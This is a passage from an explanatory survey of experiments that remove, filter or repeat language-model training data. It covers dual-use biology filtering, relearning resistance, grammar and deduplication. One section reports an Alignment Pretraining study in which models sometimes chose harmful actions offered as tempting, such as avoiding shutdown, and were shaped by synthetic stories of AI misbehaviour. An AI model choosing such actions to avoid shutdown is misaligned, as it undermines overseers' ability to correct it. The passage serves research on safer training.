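Comparing the two sets of wrong answers in the Persian experiment measures the effect of such clues more directly. After every sentence that named a subject was removed, accuracy was 42.4 percent with random alternatives and 32.4 percent with hard ones. The training was identical, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from the choice of wrong answers. Among facts that the model got right in English, it did better on those about Persian subjects than on those about internationally known ones when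 the alternatives were random (55.2 against 48.7 percent), but worse when they were hard (25.0 against 41.5 percent). A Persian name is a strong hint when only one of the five cities offered is in Iran, but almost no help when all five are.

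## Removing a whole subject area

When researchers remove only the documents that state one fact, the model may still infer the fact from related material. Removing the whole subject prevents most of these inferences. Developers who want to release models that never learned a dangerous subject are also interested in this method. The difficulty is deciding which of several hundred million documents belong to the subject.

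### How a filter identifies a subject

A filter's recall is the share of documents on the subject that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are on the subject. A stricter filter usually has higher recall and lower precision. If recall is low, the model can still learn the subject from the remaining documents. If precision is low, the model loses harmless text, often from neighbouring subjects that it should still learn.

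The simplest filter is a blocklist of terms specific to the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to filter out one area of biology. They had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, then dropped terms that were also common in other biology papers, leaving 6,178. A document matched if it contained at least two of them.

In a set of labelled test documents, the list flagged 98 percent of those about the subject, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were about the subject. Precision must be much lower on real web text, because more than a third of the test documents were about the subject and very few web pages are. The list flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. If 1 percent of all the pretraining documents were about the subject, about seven in eight of the flagged ones would be unrelated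 to it.

A trained classifier can use context, but it needs more computing to run than a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 labelled documents and applied it only to documents that the blocklist had flagged, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. They were more worried about missing documents on the subject than about removing unrelated ones, so they removed any document to which the classifier gave a probability of about 1 percent or more. When they tried a threshold of 50 percent, the blocklist and classifier together removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents.

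### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues removed a set of topics in dual-use biology, which served as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a mid-training stage they call annealing. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly academic writing and worked instructions.

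The main comparison has three models, the first of which trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the team used a strong filter that removed every document the blocklist flagged, in both pretraining and annealing. For the third, they used a weak filter that did the same in pretraining, but in annealing removed a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flagged it. All three models trained on 550 billion tokens, because the team reused some of the remaining text to replace what the filters removed. In the third model's annealing data, they also filled the gaps with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had not, to keep the amount of science normal.

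The team tested knowledge of the removed subject with multiple-choice questions written by experts, but many were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The team dropped those 405. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model is shown each option separately and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25 percent on either version.

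| Arm | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing | Subject, options shown | Subject, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 8.42 | 9.36 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 8.42 | 4.96 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

(The figures are percentages, of documents in the columns on removal and of correct answers in the rest.)

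Both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when the options were hidden, but 9 or 10 points above it when the options were shown. Some of that margin probably comes from clues in the options that the team's screening missed, and some may come from ordinary biology that the filter was not meant to remove. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the gap between the models, because the unfiltered and weak-filter models both gained about two points when the team gave them extra practice on such questions.

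The last column is an average over four tests of general knowledge and language. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from a test of predicting the final word of a passage, on which the model trained with that filter scored 54.1 percent and the unfiltered model 47.1. There is no obvious reason why removing biology would help with that, and the table has only one training run per condition, so the difference may well be chance. The half-point loss under the strong filter is also too small to interpret, but the results do rule out serious damage to general performance.

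The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the test supplied a passage containing the answer, much as Cohen and colleagues' anonymised models did. O'Brien and colleagues also added false versions of the removed papers during annealing, expecting this to suppress the models' knowledge of the subject further. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and on some tests the models did better on the subject than before. They suspect that biological-sounding text, even when wrong, helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

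Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject, but it quickly restored the knowledge in models that had learned the subject and had it suppressed after pretraining. The filtered models also relearned slowly from text on the subject itself. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as the models with suppressed knowledge, though those tokens amount to less than a thousandth of the original training data.

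### Removing tokens instead of documents

If a farming article has one sentence about an animal disease, a document-level filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while keeping knowledge of biology.

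Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads text in both directions, and ran that instead.

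They tried two ways of removing a token. In loss masking, the model still receives the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Token removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

The document-level classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Many documents that were mostly about something else also contained a few medical tokens. To compare document-level and token-level filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For any given loss on medical papers, token-level filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers, so it did less harm to a related subject.

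To measure how the effect changes with scale, they calculated a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document-level filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures were smaller for smaller models. Unfiltered models get much better at medicine as they grow, and filtered ones improve more slowly, so the gap widens. (Filtering for text quality can go the other way, with a benefit that reverses at larger scale.)

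The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size and varied by a factor of about 900 across their models. The estimate therefore seems to rely on extrapolating the unfiltered models' curve to models smaller than any in the series. Loss on medical text also favours these methods because they directly stop the model from training on medical tokens.

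Other tests still showed an effect in the same direction. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, under both document-level and token-level filtering, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. The two methods differed more clearly when the models had to write answers. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model named bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document-level filtering had a milder effect.

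When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if it was set to remove far more text, but then the models got worse at everything and needed more training to make up for it. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, which fits the earlier finding that changing the text later in training leaves much of a model's existing knowledge in place.

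Rathi and Radford point out that filtering might eventually become less effective as models become more capable, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is far too small to test this.

### Whether missing information explains slow relearning

The Deep Ignorance models relearn slowly, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the missing information does not necessarily explain this. How much information a model holds is a separate property from how fast it learns, so removing the information does not determine how fast it learns.

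One of their examples uses a model with a single weight, which starts at zero. Most training examples pull the weight towards zero, but one pulls it towards a hidden value Y, which is either +1 or −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, that example moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × Y. Each later example then shrinks the weight by a tenth:

weight after k later examples = 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × Y

The weight ends at plus or minus 0.1 if the special example comes last, and at about plus or minus 0.012 if twenty others follow it. Its sign reveals Y in both cases, so the two models hold exactly the same information. But the second model is further from the right answer and can need more steps to relearn it. Rosati and colleagues also varied the order of training text for a real model with 160 million weights, and relearning generally took less time when the relevant text had come later.

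A model that has never seen a subject may still learn it quickly, because the rest of its training has taught it nearly everything the subject requires. For example, a filter that removes virology papers leaves most of chemistry, statistics and general biology in the training data.

Rosati and colleagues then examined the released Deep Ignorance models and found that the difference in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered models could disappear, or even reverse, without any change to either model's initial answers. The difference therefore can't be due only to what filtering removed. In their introduction, they also suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance to relearning. The evidence for that is thinner, since their tests had three repeats and ran for fewer than 300 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000. In their discussion, they conclude more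 narrowly that missing information alone is not enough to certify that a model will be slow to relearn.

The objection doesn't affect the low scores that the filtered models had before any further training, which still show that the removed documents taught the subject. It also doesn't affect the compute slowdown in the medical experiments, because that was measured by comparing models at the end of pretraining. It does apply to Rathi and Radford's tests of relearning, in which models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining. Filtering may well have contributed to such differences, but comparing relearning speeds doesn't show how much.

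### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning facts but not from learning tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't state them. The tendencies require no particular facts, and a model could pick them up almost anywhere in its training data. The team tested two existing models with 1.7 billion weights, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training that encouraged harmful answers, and it gave more harmful answers than the other model under some kinds of prompting. In other work, keeping or adding toxic text made it easier to train toxicity out of a model later.

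A model trained on many stories in which AI systems deceive people might learn to predict that an AI assistant deceives people, and then do so itself when told it is one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. The unfiltered model started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered checkpoint. For the second model, the team used a blocklist to flag documents about AI, which made up 9.30 percent of pretraining documents and 7.88 percent of mid-training documents, and replaced them with other text from the corpus. The team trained the last two models on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

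Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. The harmful action was always tempting, for instance because it would let the AI avoid a shutdown. The team had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, with almost 3,000 per question in each version. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

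| Text about AI | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Removed | 31 | 22 |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI changed behaviour, although the results on toxic text might suggest otherwise. Adding a much smaller amount of text about well-behaved AI changed it more. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because both models received the same amount of synthetic text about similar situations and only the AI's choices differed. The examples of bad behaviour had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. The examples of good behaviour improved answers to both sets of questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

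The results have some limits. Each condition was a single run, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, and the error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompts. The mid-training data also included multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world without a list of options.

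All four models then went through the same post-training, in which developers teach a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model with added bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, later training can reverse a text's effect on a model's behaviour. There is no obvious equivalent for filtered knowledge, since later training can't build on facts the model never learned.

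For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a statement of the values they wanted the model to have. They had another model write short first-person comments on training documents, based on the constitution, and added them to about 10 percent of the documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens each and made up 0.55 percent of the training text. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

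One model trained with the comments from the start, one received them only in mid-training, one received them in both stages, and one never did. For a fifth, the team left harmful documents, 5.5 percent of all tokens, in the batches to preserve the data order but did not train on them. The models that received comments only early or only late trained on the same set of tokens and differed only in when the comments appeared. All five models then received identical post-training.

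The models trained with the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in a set of moral dilemmas not covered in training. The other models, including the one trained without the harmful documents, favoured learning and creativity. The models with early comments also chose risky actions less often, while adding comments only in mid-training did not change how often models chose them. As in the study by Tice and colleagues, adding a small amount of text showing the desired behaviour had more effect than removing a much larger amount of unwanted text.

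The two studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Minder and colleagues found that late comments made the model resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers but didn't change its values. The tests may explain some of the disagreement, since Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents were much closer to their questions than the constitution's comments were to the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues also found that starting early mattered more in the larger setup, where its advantage over late comments in avoiding risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points to 19. But the larger setup had a bigger model and five times as much text, so it isn't clear which caused the increase.

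The benefits also depended on the post-training. In Minder and colleagues' usual post-training data, the assistant answered in the same voice and with the same values as the comments. When they kept the questions but used ordinary answers from existing datasets, the benefits shrank. Giving every model the same post-training makes the comparison fair, but the size of the difference still depends on which post-training is used.

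## Removing a grammatical construction

Researchers can remove a single grammatical construction from a corpus, such as one kind of question, and test whether a model trained on the remaining text can still tell correct uses of it from incorrect ones. The result matters to linguists because children master some constructions that they rarely or never hear, and one school of linguists concludes that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A language model starts from random weights, so if it can learn a construction from other kinds of sentences, that conclusion looks weaker.

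### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence for a construction is any sentence that contains it, while indirect evidence is any other sentence that could help a learner work out the rule. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", for example, the verb agrees with "sketch" rather than the nearer noun, "lights". Other sentences with a subject of this form are direct evidence. "The sketch doesn't appear" is indirect evidence because it shows that verbs agree with their subjects. "She bought a sketch of lights" is also indirect evidence because it shows that "of lights" can describe a sketch.

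The usual test is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and the ungrammatical "A sketch of lights don't appear". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Several of the experiments below take their pairs from BLiMP, a collection of 67 English tests with 1,000 pairs each.

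### Filtered-corpus training

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, removed fifteen constructions, one at a time, from an 83-million-token corpus of English Wikipedia text. They used a program to label the grammatical role of each word, then dropped every sentence that matched a pattern. The filters removed between 0.01 and 18.5 percent of the sentences, with the largest cut for subjects like "a sketch of lights". The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and randomly trimmed every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, gives more detail on the experiment.

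Some filters removed a construction only when it contained words from the test. One dropped sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" came before a noun from the test pairs, such as "horses". The training data still had "those" before other nouns, and the model could learn from other sentences that "horses" is plural.

The team trained 160 models, half of them transformers and half LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Both had about 67 million weights. For each construction, the team calculated:

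change in accuracy = accuracy of the filtered model − average accuracy of the unfiltered models of the same design

Most of the changes in accuracy were negative but close to zero. The clearest exceptions were subjects like "a sketch of lights", words such as "ever" after "only", and quantifiers after "there are" (English allows "there are many people here" but not "there are all people here"). Transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs (a loss of about 3.85 nats per token against 3.98), but filtering reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both.

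A small fall in accuracy can hide a larger effect. If a model prefers the correct sentence by 3 nats before filtering and by 1 nat after it, its accuracy stays the same. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally shrank these margins, so the models had learned something from the removed sentences.

As with facts, removal can't suppress what a model never learned. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained transformers of the same design on the unfiltered corpus. These models scored only 55 percent on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", and 31 percent on questions with "ever". Readers can therefore infer little about indirect evidence from a small drop on those two tests.

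### "A beautiful five days"

English normally puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days", and uses "a" with singular nouns. "A beautiful five days" breaks both patterns, but speakers accept it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) chose this article-adjective-numeral-noun construction because it is rare. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million tokens, about 0.02 percent of its utterances. They removed these examples, repeated other sentences to restore the token count, and trained models from scratch with three seeds.

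Their test was stricter than a single minimal pair. The model had to score each correct phrase above four incorrect versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with the article, adjective or number missing. The score was:

score = (1 ÷ n) × log [p(phrase | preceding words) ÷ p₀(phrase)]

n is the number of tokens in the phrase, p is the probability the model assigns to the phrase, and p₀ is the phrase's probability based only on how common each token is. Dividing by p₀ keeps a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common.

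Models trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent of the items right, and models that had seen no examples of the construction got 47 percent. Ranking the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20 percent of the time, far below 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance lower, at 6.25 percent, because they treated the four comparisons as independent coin flips, but the comparisons aren't independent, since the correct phrase's score appears in all four.

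The pair also considered whether their search had missed some examples. They left 300 scrambled phrases, such as "a five beautiful days", in the corpus to test whether so few could teach a model the scrambled order. The results hardly changed. Even models trained on a full set of phrases like "five beautiful a days" scored 37 percent on that order, lower than other models scored on the real construction after being trained without it.

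To find out where the knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions. The phrase's score fell substantially when they removed sentences that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". It also fell when they removed text until adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often (adjectives had originally done so 14.6 times as often). Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference. In a control, removing random text equal in amount to the largest of these removals lowered the score less than either of the first two did.

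Training on "a few days" therefore seems to help a model learn "a beautiful five days". However, this part of the experiment scored only the correct phrase, not the incorrect versions. It shows that related sentences make the phrase more probable, but not how much of the 47 percent they account for.

### Inserting invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, reached a more negative result by adding sentences instead of removing them. They put invented words into 675,000 Wikipedia sentences, about 16 million words, and trained a small model that fills in blanked-out words. Each inserted sentence appeared between 0 and 100 times. In one of the seven tests, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself" after training on one of these:

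| Type of evidence | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | wug has devoted herself |
| Indirect, different words | wug is painting herself |
| Indirect, different structure | wug judges her work |

Direct evidence generally worked, although some tests needed many more repetitions than others. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped in only about half of the tests. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and in one test, training on sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" made the model worse at recognising that "wug" takes an object, apparently because it had learned that nothing follows the word.

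Removal experiments test whether a model that has already learned the words well can extend a rule to a new setting. In the experiment by Oba and colleagues, ordinary text already teaches the rule, and the model has to learn from a handful of sentences whether an unknown word is feminine, plural or transitive. The direct evidence was identical to the correct test sentence, so the model could succeed by memorising it. Some of the indirect evidence was ambiguous, since "her" in "wug judges her work" might refer to somebody else.

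The labels in the two experiments also don't match. Patil and colleagues removed "those horses" but kept "those" before other nouns, and counted the remaining sentences as indirect evidence. The nearest equivalent in the other experiment is the second row of the table, where results were mixed, not the third, where they were poor.

Oba and colleagues' invented words were single symbols, with no spelling or endings that could serve as clues. When they tried pronounceable invented nouns with a plural "s", models scored 81 to 91 percent on three agreement tests before seeing any inserted sentences, compared with 47 to 62 percent with the bare symbols. Their negative result therefore applies to words without the clues that real words usually have, in a model trained on much less text than the others.

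### Leftover word patterns

Models may need little grammar to produce the positive results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ask whether local word patterns that survive the filters keep accuracy above chance. For example, a model might prefer "herself" only because a woman's name came shortly before it.

Misra and Mahowald tested a simple version of this idea with a 4-gram model, which uses counts to predict each word from the three before it. It got none of the "beautiful five days" items right, so counts of exact word sequences are not enough. But a neural network can also learn patterns over kinds of words, such as "a" followed by any adjective. Their balancing experiment suggests that this pattern contributes.

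For each construction, Dai and colleagues took the sentences that Patil and colleagues' filter did not match and selected the 60,000 that most supported correct judgements, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They selected them using influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining. They then retrained models without those sentences. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than with random removal for all fifteen constructions and all five sets of initial weights.

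Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test did less damage. The influential sentences were only slightly closer to the test in vocabulary than random sentences were, but much closer in structure. For the eleven constructions where the team could compare structure, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate for random sentences.

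Local patterns could still explain the results. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", supported judgements about reflexives after a long subject. It shares grammatical structure with the test sentences, but it also contains a plural noun shortly before "themselves". The 60,000 were also not checked by hand for direct evidence that the filters had missed.

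### A test on child-sized corpora

The poverty of the stimulus argument holds that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn knowledge. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* by training language models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range of estimates for what a child hears by age five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech.

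The question test measured whether a model had learned which auxiliary verb to move to the front. "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not. The filter removed every question with a relative clause attached to its subject, which was 0.22 percent of sentences. The filter for reflexives removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in "self" or "selves", which was 0.067 percent. The team then read 1,000 remaining sentences for each construction that were likely to contain it, and found none for questions and six for reflexives.

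They compared these corpora with versions that had the same number of sentences and contained the direct evidence at its natural rate. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four.

| Test and training words | Transformer, evidence kept | Transformer, removed | LSTM, removed | 5-gram, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 10M | 55.0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
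| Questions, 30M | 53.3 | 54.7 | 50.6 | 56.8 |
| Questions, 50M | 54.1 | 53.8 | 45.8 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives, 10M | 53.4 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 |
| Reflexives, 30M | 57.3 | 57.6 | 51.7 | 43.1 |
| Reflexives, 50M | 62.1 | 65.1 | 55.4 | 43.1 |

Removing the direct evidence made little difference to the transformers, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they can generalise from indirect evidence alone. The question results only weakly support that conclusion, because the transformers barely learned the rule even with direct evidence, and the 5-gram model outperformed them at every size. GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent, so the test is learnable, but the experiment did not remove the direct evidence from the training data of any model that had learned the rule.

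The reflexive results are better evidence, because the transformers improved with more text while the 5-gram model stayed below chance. Most of the gain came from sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where matching the nearest noun gives the right answer. At 50 million words, the transformers trained on filtered text scored 79.9 percent on those sentences and 50.3 percent on ones like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

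Yang and colleagues also tested two other constructions, including the contraction "wanna", and the models performed above chance. The researchers could not identify direct evidence to remove for either construction, so the results show what the models learned from the text but not what they could learn if such evidence were removed.

### Grammar compared with facts

Removal seems to do less harm to grammar than to facts, perhaps because more evidence remains in the corpus. A filter that removes every subject like "a sketch of lights" still leaves millions of sentences in which verbs agree with their subjects, but removing every document that gives Dante's birthplace may leave few clues to it.

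But the tests differ too much to settle the matter. A model passes a minimal pair if it even slightly prefers the correct sentence, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' models had to produce the answer themselves. The OLMo experiments also showed that facts can survive a narrow removal. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed constructions and facts from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens, the pattern reversed. Accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of four constructions, but by only 3 to 4 points for facts.

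The difference may be partly due to how much each filter removed. Patil and colleagues removed "ever" after "only" but left it after "not", while Sindlinger and colleagues targeted words like "ever" across the settings that permit them. The broader filter leaves fewer similar constructions from which a model could infer the rule.

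## Deduplicating the corpus and varying the number of copies

Researchers can vary how many copies of a text the model trains on, rather than removing every document about a subject. Web corpora contain many repeated texts, so one way to do this is deduplication, which removes all but one copy of each. Other teams have inserted texts a chosen number of times, up to 256. These experiments help to explain why models recite some passages word for word, and to determine whether a few hundred copies of a text still affect a model when the corpus has hundreds of billions of tokens.

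### How deduplication works

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, the web corpus that Kandpal and colleagues later used for their removal experiment. C4's creators had already removed duplicate paragraphs, but their method missed many duplicates. Lee and colleagues caught more by using one method for exact copies of a passage and another for near-copies of a whole document.

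The exact method finds any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once. Comparing every passage with every other would take too long, so the program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end. Sorting puts positions that begin with the same text next to each other. The suffixes of "banana", for example, sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. The program goes through the sorted list once, marks neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens, and cuts the repeated run out of one of the documents. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the corpus.

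This method can miss pages made from a template, such as flight adverts that are identical except for the cities and months. To find those, the second method treats each document as the set of all its runs of five tokens and measures the overlap between two sets with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in either

If two 100-token pages differ by one token in the middle, each has 96 five-token runs, and they share 91 of them. The two pages have 101 distinct runs between them, so their Jaccard index is 91 ÷ 101, or 0.90.

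C4 has 360 million documents and therefore about 65 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare directly. A technique called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. It converts each run of tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, then keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature. The more runs two documents share, the more of their signatures agree. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, two documents with a Jaccard index of s become a candidate pair with this probability:

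P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the program picks out a pair of documents as a candidate is 99.5 percent for a similarity index of 0.8, about 30 percent for 0.7 and under 2 percent for 0.6, so it finds nearly all the close matches and ignores most of the rest. It then checks each candidate pair by counting how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or change to turn one document into the other. If that number is less than a fifth of the longer document's length, the two count as duplicates. The program then groups linked duplicates into clusters. Most clusters in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 documents.

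### Training on deduplicated text

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and one on each of its two deduplicated versions, for about two passes through the corpus. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

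| Training text | Duplicates found in C4 | Tokens copied after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 3.04% of documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 7.18% of tokens | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more after one pass over the training data. After two passes, it cut copying by a factor of about six for near-duplicate removal and nine for exact removal. The second pass gives the model another copy of everything, which may be why the deduplicated models copied more after it. With only one run per corpus, the change could also be due to chance.

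The deduplicated corpora were slightly smaller, so the models trained on them took fewer steps, but a few percent less training could hardly reduce copying this much. Deduplication did not make the models worse in general. On text with no near-copy in C4, smaller models trained on the three versions had about the same loss. On text that did have near-copies there, the models trained on the original corpus did better, as expected if they had memorised it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether deduplication makes a model lose useful knowledge, such as well-known quotations or answers to factual questions.

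Carlini, Lee and colleagues later tested the same three models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They gave each model the beginnings of sequences from the original C4 and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the model trained on the original text. Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that heavily repeated texts also exist in many slightly different versions, some of which any practical method will miss.

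The reduction was only threefold in this test, but Carlini and colleagues gave the model the start of each passage, while Lee and colleagues measured what a model writes unprompted. A model trained on deduplicated text may still be able to complete a passage that it would almost never produce without a prompt.

### How repetition affects the rest of the model

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. To study this, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 percent of those tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from a small sample of text, repeated many times. The team varied the sample's size but kept its share of training at 10 percent, so a sample equal to 1 percent of the training tokens appeared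 10 times and one equal to 0.01 percent appeared 1,000 times.

An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm, while very small and very large numbers did little. When 0.1 percent of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million weights predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size trained on unique text. For larger models, the most harmful number of repeats was lower. Extrapolating from this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that even two copies could harm models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they expected less damage in practice because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens.

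They explain the pattern with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token and one half that size has about 2.2. A model that has fully memorised a text has a loss of zero on it. If memorising the repeated tenth of the data makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is:

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats

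This is slightly below 2.0, so gradient descent can favour memorising the sample even though it makes the model much worse on new text. The harm is greatest when the model can only just memorise the sample, because the model can't memorise a very large sample, and a tiny one takes up little of its capacity.

Repeated training data did the most damage to the models' ability to copy earlier text. The team tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When only 3 percent of training tokens came from repeated text, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as normal models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same amount of repetition did no more harm than shrinking the model by a factor of 1.15.

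This kind of copying seems to depend on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that collects information from earlier tokens to help predict the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, finds the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. After a text has mentioned "Dursley" once, an induction head can complete the name the next time it begins. This works even on random sequences of tokens, so the model doesn't need to have memorised anything in training.

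Hernandez and colleagues measured how strongly the heads attended to the right earlier token in repeated random sequences. Training on 3 percent repeated data lowered this score as much as making the model 32 percent smaller would, on average, again a larger effect than on ordinary text. Individual predictions also showed the effect. At one repeat of "Dursley", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave the final piece of the name a probability of 92 percent, while its counterpart trained on repeated data gave it 10 percent.

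The experiment clearly shows that repeated data weakened both the models' ability to copy text and their induction heads. It provides less direct evidence that the weaker heads caused the poorer copying, because the two declined together and the team could not trace the two-layer model's errors to a particular head.

### Assigning the number of copies at random

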